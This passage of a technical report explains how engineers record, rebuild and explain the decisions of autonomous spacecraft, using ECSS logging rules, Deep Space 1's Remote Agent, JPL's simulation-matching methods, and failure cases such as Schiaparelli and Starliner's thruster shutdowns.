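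Mandrake calls this the "streetlight effect", after the man who looks for his keys under the lamp because that is where he can see. As one remedy, the software described in Mobility Engineering could use an adaptive threshold instead of a fixed one. An adaptive threshold might flag the dips even though nobody had predicted them, but after a few weeks it might also adjust to them and stop flagging them.

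The spacecraft could also send the lowest and highest value of every channel every 10 minutes, whether or not anything has triggered. For 500 channels, that is 16,000 bits each time, an average of 27 bits per second, or 1.3% of the link. At 10 samples a second, the onboard software would catch most of the dips, and the star tracker's minimum voltage would fall to zero several times a day, though somebody would still have to look at it. This is a better option here than saving one randomly chosen minute a day, which would take 40 minutes of link time and have only about a 0.6% chance of including one of the eight daily dips.

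When the software detects a fault, ECSS requires its report to identify the anomaly, give its time, and include the data used to detect it, which can range from a single snapshot to a history. The ground must also be able to obtain any parameter that an onboard autonomous function uses, including its inputs and outputs. This is much closer to a decision trace than NASA's requirement for health and status data. However, access on request does not guarantee that the spacecraft kept the values from the moment of the decision, and these provisions do not cover the options a planner rejected.

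### Recorders that outlive the spacecraft

Aircraft carry crash-resistant recorders, and investigators of the 2003 Columbia accident recovered a data recorder from the shuttle's debris. The nearest equivalent for uncrewed spacecraft is the Reentry Breakup Recorder (REBR), from the Aerospace Corporation, a US research organisation. It is designed mainly to measure how discarded spacecraft break up in the atmosphere, so that engineers can better predict the danger to people below. Kapoor's 2003 design paper, *The Reentry Breakup Recorder*, also proposes it as a "black box" for vehicles meant to survive re-entry.

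The recorder has its own battery and sensors, and its only connection to the host vehicle is mechanical, so it keeps working when the host loses power. *Reentry Breakup Recorder*, by Ailor, Weaver and colleagues, describes the version that flew, a 4-kilogram device 30 centimetres across with a heat shield. It starts recording when drag decelerates the host at 0.0125 g, an eightieth of Earth's surface gravity. The recorder comes free as the host breaks up and sends its data through the Iridium satellite phone network as it falls, so nobody has to find it.

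REBR flew on four cargo ships returning from the International Space Station in 2011 and 2012, and three flights succeeded. The failure was on Europe's ATV-2, where the recorder sat near the propulsion system. Ailor and colleagues thought an explosion there might have caused the failure, and they moved the recorder to the front hatch for the next European flight, which succeeded. On the two flights in 2012, the recorders captured 694 and 386 seconds of data.

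These recordings show when the recorder shook, turned and heated up, but they contain much less information about the host. In their timeline of the 2012 flights, Ailor and colleagues put a question mark after several events, including the start of the main structural breakup. They proposed wireless sensors around the host to fill the gap. On an autonomous spacecraft, the recorder also cannot store the planner's decisions, because it has no data connection. Storing them would require a feed from the flight computer, preferably one-way, so that a fault in either device could not easily spread to the other.

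The European Space Agency plans a more ambitious test in 2027 with Draco, a satellite built to break up during reentry. Nearly 200 sensors and four cameras will record the breakup, and a 40-centimetre capsule will store the data, according to European Spaceflight's *ESA’s Draco Reentry Mission Clears Its Critical Design Review*. The capsule will then open a parachute and transmit through another satellite. It will send between 20 MB and 1 GB, depending on how long it has before it crashes, according to ESA's *First parachute drop testing a success for Draco* (2026). The order of transmission matters a great deal because the capsule may crash before it sends everything.

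Both designs depend on communications satellites overhead. A probe that crashes on Triton would have none unless the mission brought its own relay.

### Clocks and altered logs

Investigators often work out causes from the order of events, and they can get that order wrong if two clocks on board disagree. Suppose a dip in power at 10:00:00.100 makes a camera reset at 10:00:00.250. If the camera's clock is 200 milliseconds behind, its log records the reset at 10:00:00.050, and it looks as though the reset caused the dip. A clock whose rate is off by one part in a million drifts by 86 milliseconds a day, so an error of this size can build up in under three days.

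ECSS requires that all onboard functions that need the time be synchronized with one central reference, and that telemetry show whether they are. The ground must be able to determine when the spacecraft sampled each reading, which can be earlier than when it built the packet. Onboard clocks must not overflow and restart from zero during the mission. A 32-bit counter of milliseconds would do that after 49.7 days, so two events that far apart could carry the same time.

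Records also need protection from the spacecraft's own restarts and overwriting. Under ECSS, stored telemetry must survive safe mode and a restart of the storage software, unless the spacecraft loses all power. The spacecraft must be able to keep the same packet in more than one store, so it can copy an important record before overwriting the buffer that holds it. The ground must also be able to check that the telemetry it received is complete. Otherwise, an investigator could mistake a gap in transmission for a period in which nothing happened.

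ECSS also requires a source label on every command, but a note in the standard counts commands released from an onboard schedule as coming from the ground. That makes sense if people wrote the schedule, but if an onboard planner wrote it, the label would attribute the planner's choices to the controllers. An autonomous mission should therefore also record who or what put each command on the schedule.

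Someone might also alter a log on purpose, or faulty software might alter it by accident. ECSS recommends authenticating commands, which makes it harder for an outsider to order a spacecraft to delete its records. Authentication does not protect the records from the spacecraft's own software or from an authorised controller. A hash, a short value computed from a block of data, can expose changes to the log. If each block includes the hash of the block before it, the hash of an altered block will no longer match the one stored in the next block.

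Software with full control of the memory could recompute the whole chain, so the spacecraft should send the latest hash to Earth at every contact. A typical 256-bit hash takes about an eighth of a second to send at 2 kbit/s. The full log can follow months later, and operators can then check whether the part the hash covers has changed since the hash was sent. The check cannot show whether the original entries were correct.

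## How do operators work out what the spacecraft did and why?

NASA had to answer this question in May 1999, when it put software called Remote Agent in charge of the Deep Space 1 probe for parts of one week. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes the software's three components. A planner turned goals, such as running the ion engine for at most 12 hours, into a schedule. An executive broke the schedule into commands and sent them. A diagnosis program called Livingstone compared the commands with sensor readings to work out which equipment was healthy.

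### Remote Agent's deadlock

The ground team followed the experiment mostly through event records. Remote Agent sent one when the planner started or finished, when a step of the plan began, and when Livingstone changed its estimate of a component, for instance from working to possibly stuck. Regular "heartbeat" messages showed that each component was still running. The team also ran copies of the planner and Livingstone on the ground and fed them telemetry from the probe.

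One of the simplest and most useful displays plotted how far the planner had got with its plan against the number of possibilities it had tried. A straight diagonal line meant steady progress, and a flat stretch meant that the planner was backing out of dead ends. On the first day, the line was much flatter than in a test on the ground the day before, which worried the team. They found that the planner was working properly but on a slightly different problem, because its file of asteroid targets did not match the one on the test computer.

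The experiment began at 11:04 a.m. Pacific time on 17 May. At about 7 a.m. the next day, the team realized that Remote Agent had not switched off the ion engine when it should have. The plan had stopped advancing, but telemetry showed that the rest of the software and the spacecraft were healthy. The executive could still accept simple commands, so the team used them to get more information and then ended the experiment. By late afternoon they had found the error in the code.

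Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, explain how it worked. Two tasks in the executive took turns, each waiting for a signal from the other. Before going to sleep, the first task checked a counter to see whether a new signal had already arrived. The failure needed an unlucky order of events:

1. The first task checks the counter and finds no new signal.
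2. The second task sends a signal, and the counter goes up.
3. The first task, relying on its earlier check, goes to sleep until the next signal.
4. The second task waits for a reply from the first, which never wakes up.

Programmers call this a deadlock. The fix is to combine the check and the decision to sleep into a single step that no other task can interrupt. More than 300 hours of system tests had not produced the deadlock, because it depended on a tiny difference in timing.

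The team could see from telemetry where the plan had stopped, but they needed the source code to learn why. A second group at NASA's Ames Research Center then tested how little information was enough to find the cause. They knew only that the failure involved communication between the planner and the executive. Starting on a Friday afternoon, some of them read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. The others built a simplified model of those lines and ran it through a model checker, a program that tries every order in which the tasks could run. The model checker found the deadlock by Sunday morning. The group had an advantage because they had found an error of the same form in another part of the executive in 1997, and several of them recognized the pattern. The code that failed in flight had not been written then.

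The team wrote a fix, but the Deep Space 1 project chose not to send it because there was too little time to test it. Remote Agent instead flew a new six-hour scenario that Friday with the error still in place. The deadlock did not recur, and JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) announced the result in June.

During the six-hour run, a sensor value went missing on board before it reached Remote Agent, so Livingstone's estimate of the ion engine's state no longer matched the engine. The loss did no harm, but Bernard and colleagues had not found its cause by the time of their report. Data also went missing on the way to Earth. Many messages could be understood only with earlier ones, and the display that tracked the plan could not handle gaps, so it sometimes showed the wrong status. An operator comparing the display with Livingstone's estimate could have found both wrong.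 Sending the full state at intervals, as well as each change, would have helped with both problems.

The diagnosis also depended on operators being able to request data from the spacecraft while the fault was still present. Operators of a probe at Neptune would wait about eight hours for each response, and the flyby might be over by then.

### Tools for the Perseverance rover

The people who monitored Remote Agent had built it, but Mars operations need tools that other engineers can use quickly. Rover teams receive large amounts of science and engineering data through orbiters and have to review it in time for the planners to finish before the day's last uplink.

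Much of this work consists of matching telemetry to the commands that should have produced it, which JPL engineers call "closing the U". Planning teams and analysis teams used to develop their tools separately. Castano and colleagues report in their 2023 study that the Perseverance and Europa Clipper missions put considerable effort into linking the two. They list several tools that Perseverance's operators use:

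- Copilot shows how a plan might play out, including the effects of activities that run longer or shorter than expected.
- Crosscheck, used together with Copilot, lets operators explore sequences that scheduling software has generated.
- Caspian displays the rover's self-driving in three dimensions, with the paths it computed, the height of the terrain and the places it considered dangerous.
- Rounds checks channels and event records against rules that engineers write, including rules about which state should follow which.

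Caspian comes closest to showing the reason for a decision. If the rover makes a wide detour, an operator can check its map to see whether a hazard blocked the direct route. If the map shows a hazard where the rover's pictures show no rock, the mapping software is more likely to be at fault than the route-finding software. Schedules have no comparable map or picture to check, so to find out why the rover skipped an observation, an operator needs the planner's estimates of the available power, time and storage.

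JPL developed Copilot's predictions for use with the Simple Planner, an onboard planner for Perseverance. In 2024, Bhamidipati and colleagues still wrote of onboard planning on Perseverance as a near-future capability. The tools in the 2023 study had therefore been used more to analyse the rover's driving than its scheduling. The study doesn't measure how quickly or accurately operators can use them to explain what the rover did.

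### Capturing goals and simulating outcomes

The JPL team behind the imagined Neptune mission has designed a method for spacecraft that write their own schedules. The method starts before a spacecraft acts, because nobody can judge whether the planner chose well without knowing what the scientists wanted.

Scientists and engineers enter their goals, the conditions attached to them and a measure of success. A goal might be to watch one spot on Triton and take more pictures if a plume appears. Success might mean observing ten plumes over the whole mission, with each counting for 10% of the campaign. Scientists and engineers also enter a probability or range for anything they are unsure about, such as how many plumes there are, how long an observation takes or how often a camera resets.

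The ground team first runs a copy of the onboard planner on the most likely case to get a quick idea of whether the goals fit together. It then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, repeating the flyby many times with different random values for everything uncertain. One run might have two plumes and a camera reset, and another might have no plumes and a slow turn. Castano and colleagues connected their simulator to MEXEC, the planning software described earlier, so the choices in each run come from the same kind of planner that would fly. The simulator also models the spacecraft's position, temperature, power and storage. Their system can handle a handful of runs or hundreds of thousands.

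Nobody can read thousands of schedules, so the software groups them into clusters, for example by which goals the spacecraft achieved. If all three desired observations succeed in 200 of 10,000 runs, the team will see an estimated 2% chance of getting all three. The random error in that estimate is about √(0.02 × 0.98 / 10,000), or 0.14 percentage points. Wrong assumptions, for example about how often plumes occur, may cause a far larger error, and more runs won't reduce it.

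After the flyby, operators can use the simulations again by selecting the cluster that most resembles the telemetry and listing the discrepancies between it and the event records. These include records that no simulation predicted and expected records that never arrived. Remote Agent's failure to stop the engine was a case of a missing record, which is easy to overlook in a long log.

### Rebuilding what happened

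To make that comparison, the ground team needs the as-executed record described earlier, including its estimates of the spacecraft's states.

Suppose the model of a camera task forecasts that the battery will be at 62% afterwards, with an uncertainty of 4 points, and a sensor then reads 56%, with an uncertainty of 2 points. A Kalman filter weights each number by one over the square of its uncertainty, so the sensor reading counts four times as much as the forecast. The combined estimate is (62 + 4 × 56) / 5 = 57.2%, with an uncertainty of about 1.8 points. If the forecasts are consistently higher than the readings, either the model is wrong or something on board is using more power than it should.

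This could expose the failing solar panels from the earlier example, which delivered 425 watt-hours over an orbit instead of 500. The loss was hidden because the planner dropped an observation. From the rebuilt record, an engineer can add up the tasks that ran and find that they used 420 watt-hours. With healthy panels, the battery would have gained 80 watt-hours, but it gained only 5. The missing 75 watt-hours show up because the engineer compares the battery's gain with the work the spacecraft did instead of the work originally planned.

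In *Operations for Autonomy*, Rossi, Verma and colleagues (2023) found that many analysts can work much as before once they have this record. An engineer who checks temperatures needs to know which instruments were on and when, but not necessarily why the planner turned them on.

For those who do need the reason, the JPL team designed a display called Downlink Inspector. It shows a task's priority, the order the planner placed the tasks in, and the periods when each limit would have allowed the task to run. Suppose Triton was in view from 10:00 to 10:20, a required turn ended at 10:08, and enough storage was free only until 10:15. A ten-minute observation could not fit, because the only possible window was the seven minutes from 10:08 to 10:15. The display also marks the tasks that affected a resource, so a scientist could see which other observation had filled the storage.

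Rossi and colleagues point out that "why" means different things to different people. A scientist might be satisfied with "the storage was full", while the engineer responsible for the planner might want to know why it allocated the storage to something else.

### What "no plume detected" means

Operators cannot answer every question from the record, because the spacecraft may not have sent the data it used to make a decision. For example, a report of no plume on Triton may only mean that the detector's threshold was too high. Castano and colleagues propose comparing the possible explanations using results from many observations, the detector's error rate, and how often plumes are likely to occur.

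They do this with a factor graph, which breaks one large probability into a product of smaller ones. Let *s* stand for the detector's setting, *x* for whether a plume exists and *z* for what the detector reports, with a number for each look at the surface. Then:

P(s, x, z) = P(s) × P(x₁) × P(z₁ | x₁, s) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(z₂ | x₂, s) × …

P(s) is the chance, before any results arrive, that the setting is right or wrong. P(z₁ | x₁, s) is the chance of the first report given the plume and the setting. P(x₂ | x₁) is the chance that a plume seen at the first look still exists at the second. Each factor involves only a few quantities, so engineers can model the factors one at a time. The same setting *s* appears in the factor for every report, which lets many uninformative results add up to evidence about the detector.

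Some made-up numbers show the effect. A correctly set detector finds 90% of plumes and gives a false alarm in 5% of views without a plume. A detector whose threshold is too high finds only 10% of plumes and never gives a false alarm. The team thinks there is a 5% chance that the threshold is too high. The spacecraft looks at a different place each time, so the results are independent apart from the shared threshold.

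| Negative results so far | Chance of a bad threshold if 30% of views contain a plume | Chance of a bad threshold if 3% of views contain a plume |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 7% | 5% |
| 5 | 22% | 7% |
| 10 | 60% | 10% |

In the middle column, one negative result is very weak evidence about the detector, and the most likely explanation is still that there was nothing to see. After ten negative results, a bad threshold is more likely than not, and the team has good reason to request a stored image or lower the threshold before the next flyby.

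The last column is less encouraging because, if plumes are rare, ten negative results are about what a healthy detector would produce. The probability of a bad threshold therefore depends heavily on how common plumes are, which is one of the things the mission is supposed to find out. A screen that shows an operator "60% chance of a bad threshold" should also show the assumed frequency of plumes.

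JPL's software can also allow for the possibility that a measurement is wrong. Suppose a magnetometer reports a sudden jump in Neptune's magnetic field that the field model says is very unlikely. The software solves the problem once with that reading and once without it, then selects the solution in which everything else fits better. This is a sensible way to catch a faulty sensor, but it could also discard a real discovery that the model did not allow for, so operators should be able to see which readings the software set aside.

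The method needs models of the spacecraft, its surroundings and its planner. Rossi and colleagues concluded that building models is hard and that a tool is less likely to be adopted if it needs new ones. When rebuilding the record of tasks and states, they avoided most of this work by reusing the models that MEXEC already needs for planning. The plume example needs additional modelling, including the detector's error rates.

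### Comparing the flight with the simulations

Once the team has a record of the flight and a set of simulated flights, it has to decide whether they match. The match need not be exact, since an observation that starts a minute late may still be good. Rossi and colleagues describe this as a change from looking for "nominal" behaviour to looking for "in-family" behaviour, meaning behaviour similar enough to the simulated outcomes to count as expected.

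In 2024, Bhamidipati and colleagues proposed measuring this similarity with dynamic time warping, a technique from speech recognition that allows for differences in speaking speed. It stretches or compresses two records in time to find their best match, without changing the order of the readings.

Suppose a simulation predicts that a spacecraft's battery will read 80, 80, 60, 40 and 40% at five successive times. In flight, the camera starts one step late, and the readings are 80, 80, 80, 60 and 50%. Comparing them step by step gives differences of 0, 0, 20, 20 and 10 percentage points, which add up to 50, mostly because of the delay.

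Time warping fills in a table instead. Each cell holds the difference between its two readings, plus the smallest of the totals in the cells above it, to its left, and diagonally above and to the left:

| Flight (down) / simulation (across) | 80 | 80 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **80** | 0 | 0 | 20 | 60 | 100 |
| **80** | 0 | 0 | 20 | 60 | 100 |
| **80** | 0 | 0 | 20 | 60 | 100 |
| **60** | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 40 |
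| **50** | 50 | 50 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

For example, the cell where both readings are 60 has a difference of 0. The totals around it are 20 above, 20 to the left and 0 on the diagonal, so its total is 0. The bottom right cell holds the total for the best match between the complete records, 20. The delay adds nothing to this total. All of it comes from the 10-point gap at the end, which is counted twice because the last flight reading matches two simulated ones. JPL's formula divides the total by the largest number in the table and subtracts the result from 1, so the similarity is 1 − 20/100 = 0.80.

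The same arithmetic shows that a high score can hide a serious problem. If the battery had instead drained quickly, with readings of 80, 60, 40, 20 and 10%, the final total would be 50 and the largest number in the table 190. The similarity would be 0.74, almost as high as before, although the battery is nearly empty. Warping keeps the early drop from adding much to the total, and dividing by 190 makes the remaining difference small. A longer record with more channels may separate the two cases better, but a team would still have to work out what score counts as in-family for each mission and keep the ordinary low-battery alarm.

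JPL's method scores tasks separately from states such as battery charge. For each task, it compares the simulated and actual periods spent in each of MEXEC's six modes. If a simulated camera task ran from 10:04 to 10:08 and the real one from 10:06 to 10:10, they share two minutes out of a combined six, an overlap of 0.33. When a task misses its simulated period completely, the overlap is zero whether the gap is five minutes or an hour, so the team also subtracts a penalty for the gap. Because the method compares every mode, a task that started but never finished scores badly.

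The software then lists the simulations that match best on tasks and those that match best on states. It averages the two scores of each simulation on both lists and reports the highest average. The assumptions behind the best match can also indicate what the spacecraft encountered. For example, if that simulation included a plume and a camera reset, the spacecraft may well have met both. If no simulation is on both lists, the formula gives no result and operators would need another procedure.

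### The 2024 test

Bhamidipati and colleagues tested the comparison on a simplified version of the Neptune mission. They simulated one hour with 10 tasks and 5 states, then made 150 variations of that run by adding biases and measurement noise. Two more simulated runs stood in for the real flight, one that resembled the variations and one that didn't.

| Run standing in for the flight | Mean similarity of tasks | Mean similarity of states |
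|---|---|---|
| In-family | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Out-of-family | 0.0014 | 0.13 |

The gap is very large, and the method clearly worked on this example, but the example was easy. In the team's plots, the out-of-family run differs from the base run in nearly everything, so an operator would have noticed it without a score. A worn component that slightly changes the timing of a few tasks would be a much harder and more useful test.

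All the data were simulated, and the 150 predicted outcomes were altered copies of a single run. The method uses many predictions because several very different actions by an autonomous spacecraft might all be correct. The test did not show whether the method can recognize a flight that matches one small cluster among many.

One run of each kind isn't enough to estimate an error rate either. To be 95% confident that the method raises false alarms on fewer than 5% of good flights, a team would need about 59 good flights, simulated or real, with no false alarms. The team would need a similar number of flights with realistic faults to learn how many faults the method misses.

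Even a reliable score would only show whether the flight resembled something the team had simulated. The 2024 paper assumes that the simulations cover the possible outcomes well enough, so it treats an out-of-family flight as an anomaly. But a spacecraft that responded correctly to something nobody had imagined would also be out-of-family, and one whose solar panels were wearing out might be in-family if the simulations had allowed for weak panels. A low score gives operators a reason to investigate, but they still need to check the hardware when the score is high.

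### Six operators and an imaginary flyby

Castano and colleagues at JPL also wanted to know whether people could work this way, so they asked six people to spend three days running part of the Neptune mission. Four came from JPL flight projects: a scientist, an instrument engineer, a mission planner and a data management engineer. The other two, a scientist and an autonomy engineer, belonged to the research team and already knew the scenario.

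The tools were mock-ups that a facilitator clicked through at the participants' request. On the first day, the group learned that the last flyby had revealed a new plume. Observing it again would conflict with the existing plan, and it might no longer be there. The researchers guided the group towards a plan that would photograph the plume only if the onboard detector found it again. On the second day, the participants studied detailed simulations and approved the plan. On the third, they received telemetry showing that the spacecraft had found and photographed the plume. But to test the operators' trust, the researchers had added a camera reset and had the spacecraft observe only the less important of the two older targets.

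The participants generally completed their tasks. They looked for differences between the telemetry and the cluster of simulations that matched it, much as they would use a single prediction on an ordinary mission. One spacecraft engineer thought the clusters could help when data are missing, by suggesting the planner's choices before its own record of them arrived. The autonomy engineer relied almost entirely on the timeline, the warnings and the resource plots, and hardly used the diagram of task dependencies. Castano and colleagues suspect that operators would need the diagram for a more complicated plan.

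The tools also let the scientists include every observation, so they argued about how to rank observations rather than which to include, as they would on a conventional mission. They didn't know exactly where the cut-off would fall. When one scientist agreed to add the new plume, the predicted chance that the scientist's own observation would happen fell from almost 100% to 70%. The scientist felt that the plan had compromised the observation, even though it was still likely.

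Some participants wanted the detailed simulations earlier. The rough predictions on the first day had suggested that the spacecraft could not observe all three plumes, and only the later simulations showed a 2% chance that it could. A scientist complained that a real team might have spent "a month of arguing" over a choice that it might not have to make. With a 2% chance, the team would almost certainly have had to choose, but the complaint shows that people's positions can depend heavily on which numbers they see first. Others found it arbitrary to choose between observations using models of poorly understood places.

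The study was a good way to find design problems, and it found several, but it is weak evidence that operators can correctly explain an autonomous spacecraft's behaviour. Two of the six participants were insiders, there was no comparison group without the tools, and the scenario contained one fault. The findings describe how participants reasoned and negotiated, but include no score for correct diagnoses and no measure of how the camera reset affected their trust. In 2023, Castano and colleagues wrote that operators in a multi-day simulation could "confidently interpret the autonomy's decisions", but operators can be confident and wrong. A stronger study would hide different faults in the telemetry and count how many the operators found.

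### The autonomy engineer

JPL's work repeatedly recommends giving the team an autonomy engineer, someone who understands both traditional operations and the onboard planner. Before a flyby, this person oversees the merging of everyone's goals into one plan. Afterwards, they explain the planner's behaviour to scientists and engineers in familiar terms. On Remote Agent, the developers could do this themselves, but a mission to Neptune might last long enough for most of its developers to leave.

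The early user studies suggested that having an autonomy engineer made operations much easier. The role also carries a risk, because a team may come to depend on that engineer's account of what the planner did, and Castano and colleagues make the same engineer responsible for how well the planner performs. Other operators should therefore be able to open the same records and check the explanation. The JPL designs allow for this by giving the power, thermal and data engineers their own displays of what the spacecraft did, next to the simulations that most resemble it. If the autonomy engineer blames a low battery on a busy schedule, the power engineer can add up the tasks and see whether the schedule was busy enough to explain it.

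## What have failure investigations gained or lost from the data?

NASA's Mars Polar Lander stopped transmitting, as planned, a few minutes before it entered the Martian atmosphere in December 1999, and nobody heard from it again. The project had decided not to send telemetry during the descent, to save money and mass. JPL's review board therefore had neither wreckage to examine nor flight data from the part of the mission in which the lander failed. It searched the design for faults that could have destroyed the lander and found several.

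The board judged the most probable cause to be a false touchdown signal that shut off the descent engines too early. The lander's legs had sensors to detect touchdown, so that the software could switch off the engines. Tests on similar hardware showed that the jolt of the legs unfolding, about 1,500 metres up, could set off a brief false signal. The designers meant the software to ignore the sensors until the lander was 40 metres above the ground, but it would have stored the false signal and acted on it at that height. The lander would then have been falling at about 13 metres per second. With its engines off and Martian gravity of 3.7 m/s², it would have hit the ground at √(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40) ≈ 22 metres per second, or nearly 80 km/h.

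This explanation fits what little the board knew, but the board could not rule out others, such as a failed heat shield or a loss of control during the descent. The uncertainty mattered because NASA was preparing a similar lander for 2001. NASA cancelled that flight, and the engineers who later sent the lander to Mars as Phoenix had to guard against every plausible fault instead of fixing one. Phoenix transmitted during its descent in 2008.

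ESA's Schiaparelli lander also crashed, in October 2016, but it was sending data to the orbiter that had carried it to Mars. Apart from an expected blackout while hot gas surrounded the lander, investigators had telemetry until about the time of the crash. They could follow the failure step by step:

1. The parachute opened, and the lander swung faster than its designers had expected. The sensor that measured its rotation reached its maximum reading.
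2. The sensor stayed at its maximum for about a second, which was longer than expected. The software kept adding up rotation at that rate, until its estimate of the lander's orientation was wrong by about 165 degrees, or nearly upside down.
3. The radar measured the distance to the ground. To get the altitude, the software multiplied the distance by the cosine of the lander's tilt. The cosine of 165 degrees is −0.97, so a distance of 3,700 metres would become an altitude of about −3,600 metres, far below the surface.
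4. The software responded as if the lander were already down. It released the parachute and fired the braking thrusters for 3 seconds instead of about 30. The lander fell the remaining 3.7 kilometres and hit the ground at roughly 540 km/h.

Telemetry helped ESA's inquiry reach a much firmer answer than the Mars Polar Lander board had, although the inquiry took seven months and the board had finished in under four. ESA also learned that the heat shield and the radar had worked, so engineers could concentrate on the models of the parachute's motion and on adding a check for impossible altitudes.

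### Incomplete records

Investigators often have some data, but not from the right place or moment. When the space shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003, its telemetry carried only part of what its sensors had measured. Columbia was the first shuttle to reach space and still had hundreds of extra sensors from its early test flights. A tape recorder stored their readings for engineers to collect after landing. The recorder was not designed to survive a crash, but searchers found it in Texas that March, and engineers could read the tape.

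The tape from Columbia showed unusual strain behind the front edge of the left wing almost six minutes before flight controllers noticed the first sensor failures in their telemetry. Together with the debris, it let the Columbia Accident Investigation Board narrow the location of the hole in the wing to one panel. A live feed of the same readings would have come too late to save the crew, because the shuttle was already re-entering the atmosphere. The better opportunity came days earlier, after launch video showed foam hitting the wing. Engineers asked for images of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, to check for damage, but managers did not pursue the request. The board gave NASA's organisation as much weight as the foam in explaining the accident.

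NASA's Ingenuity helicopter, which flew on Mars from 2021, lost contact near the end of its 72nd flight in January 2024. It navigated by tracking features on the ground with a camera. Telemetry showed that about 20 seconds after take-off, over smooth ripples of sand, the software could no longer find enough features to track. Contact broke off before touchdown, so the data did not cover the landing. Later photographs showed broken rotor blades, one of them some distance away.

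The team at first suspected that the blades had hit the ground. After a longer investigation, JPL concluded that the helicopter had probably landed with too much sideways speed and pitched so abruptly that the blades snapped under the load. Its engineers described this as the most likely of several scenarios that fitted the data. The cause of the navigation error is fairly certain because it was recorded in the telemetry, but the account of the landing is a reconstruction.

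DART, a 2005 NASA spacecraft that shares its name with the later asteroid mission, was meant to approach an old satellite entirely by itself. It sent telemetry but could not receive commands. Its software kept an estimate of its position and speed, and whenever the estimate strayed too far from the measurements, the software reset the estimate using a satellite-navigation receiver. The receiver's speed readings were off by about 0.6 metres per second, so each new estimate strayed as well, and DART kept burning fuel on needless corrections.

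The ground team could see that fuel was running low but could do nothing about it. DART then bumped into the satellite at about 1.5 metres per second. Its collision-avoidance software did not prevent this because it relied on the same wrong position estimate, which would also have misled an investigator who read nothing else. NASA's investigators found that the project had known about the receiver's error before launch but had not put the correction into the software, so better logging was not needed to discover the error.

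### Starliner's early warnings

Boeing's Starliner capsule carries astronauts to the International Space Station. Boeing owns the spacecraft, and NASA buys its flights as a service. A service module behind the capsule holds the thrusters, small rocket engines that fire in short pulses to steer Starliner in orbit.

Some of these thrusters failed on both uncrewed test flights. NASASpaceflight (2026) recounts that on the first flight, in December 2019, an error in the mission clock kept the guidance software from working out when to make the burn that should have put Starliner into its proper orbit. The thrusters fired far too much, and ten failed. The thruster failures were not among the three main problems that NASA and Boeing's review team had to investigate, which were two coding errors and an unexpected loss of the radio link. On the second flight, in May 2022, three more thrusters failed.

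New Space Economy gives the fullest account of why engineers learned so little from these failures. Starliner's computers could command thruster pulses as short as five milliseconds, but the telemetry system recorded the pressure in each thruster's combustion chamber much less often, so many pulses fell between samples. The slow sampling also caused aliasing, in which a signal that changes too fast for the sampling rate appears in the data as a false, slower pattern. Engineers attributed the early failures to faulty sensors, but the thrusters themselves had been losing performance.

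Sparse telemetry makes it easy to mistake a thruster fault for a sensor fault. Suppose the telemetry shows normal pressure during one pulse, almost none during the next, and normal pressure again after that. The thruster may have misfired, the sample may have come just after the pulse ended, or the sensor may have a loose connection. A full pressure curve would usually distinguish these cases. A failing thruster might produce a low curve that sags further with each pulse, while a loose connection would probably cause a sudden jump. With only a few scattered points, a sensor fault is a reasonable guess, and it is also the most convenient one for a team that wants to fly again.

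The only source here for the five-millisecond figure is New Space Economy's article, which names no author. The article also omits the telemetry rate, so readers cannot calculate from it how many pulses went unseen. But other accounts of NASA's 2026 investigation report support the main point. SpaceQ (2026) lists better telemetry sample rates among the investigators' lessons, because they would make anomalies easier to detect and resolve. Briefly's *NASA says Boeing, leadership to blame for Starliner* adds that the two uncrewed flights lacked onboard data storage. According to that summary, the shortage of data led to the acceptance of anomalies whose root causes had not been resolved.

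The lack of storage is harder to excuse than the slow telemetry. Starliner's capsule comes back to Earth, unlike a probe at Neptune, which has to send its records by radio. A recorder in the capsule could have stored the thrusters' pressure readings at the full rate, however narrow the radio link was, and investigators could have retrieved them after landing. This would have been especially useful because the thrusters are on the service module, which the capsule drops before landing and which burns up in the atmosphere.

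Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, puts more of the blame on people. In a letter to NASA's staff, published by NASASpaceflight, he wrote that investigators of the two uncrewed flights often stopped at the direct cause of a problem and either fixed that cause or accepted the problem as unexplained. He added that some of the direct causes they identified were wrong because of "insufficient rigor in following the data to its logical conclusion".

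The two explanations are compatible if the gap in the data should itself have been a warning. Engineers cannot follow data they do not have, but a careful team that could not tell a bad sensor from a bad thruster would have asked for faster sampling, or tested a thruster on the ground, before putting astronauts on board.

The team also had results from tests done before the 2019 flight. The Space Review's *We failed them* reports that these tests had shown the thrusters might exceed the temperatures for which Boeing had qualified them. NASA accepted the risk of thruster problems on the crewed flight without resolving the heating issue. The investigators wrote that this decision mischaracterized the severity of the risk.

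### Five thrusters on the way to the station

Starliner launched on 5 June 2024 carrying the astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams. As it approached the station the next day, the onboard software disabled five of the service module's thrusters.

The software worked as its designers intended. It checked the pressure in each combustion chamber and classed a thruster as "failed off" if the pressure was too low, meaning that the thruster had not fired properly when commanded. The guidance software then stopped using that thruster. According to New Space Economy, this rule exists because a thruster that burns badly can leave propellant behind, which might detonate. Emily B (2026), in *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028*, stresses that the thrusters' chamber pressure had gone outside the software's limits and that the thrusters had not physically failed. But the pressure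 really had dropped, and one of the five thrusters never worked properly again, so the "failed off" classifications were not simply false alarms.

Each removal protected the spacecraft from one dangerous thruster, but together they left it without full control. Starliner could no longer move forward towards the station, and it could turn only weakly in two directions. The investigators judged that it could not dock until some of the thrusters were working again. Wilmore took manual control while the ground team sent commands to fire the disabled thrusters one at a time. Four responded well enough to use again, and Starliner docked.

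The rescue therefore depended on people overruling an automatic fault response. They could do so because they knew which thrusters the software had removed and could test whether one still worked with a short firing. With a four-hour signal delay, as at Neptune, the same design would have left the spacecraft drifting. The Space Review reports that the investigators also supported the decision to continue the approach, because they thought backing away for another attempt or returning to Earth at once could have worsened the thruster problems and put the crew in greater danger.

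The automatic guidance may also have contributed to the trouble. SpaceQ reproduces the investigators' list of probable causes, which includes the mechanical demand from the guidance system's requests to fire. Every firing heats a thruster and the parts around it. Once the software removes a thruster, the others have to fire more, so they may heat up faster and reach the pressure limit sooner. This last step is an inference from how the system works. The investigators found that Wilmore's manual piloting had not specifically contributed to the shutdowns. It is easier to determine whether the pilot or the software contributed to a failure if the log labels the source of each command.

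### A long search for the cause

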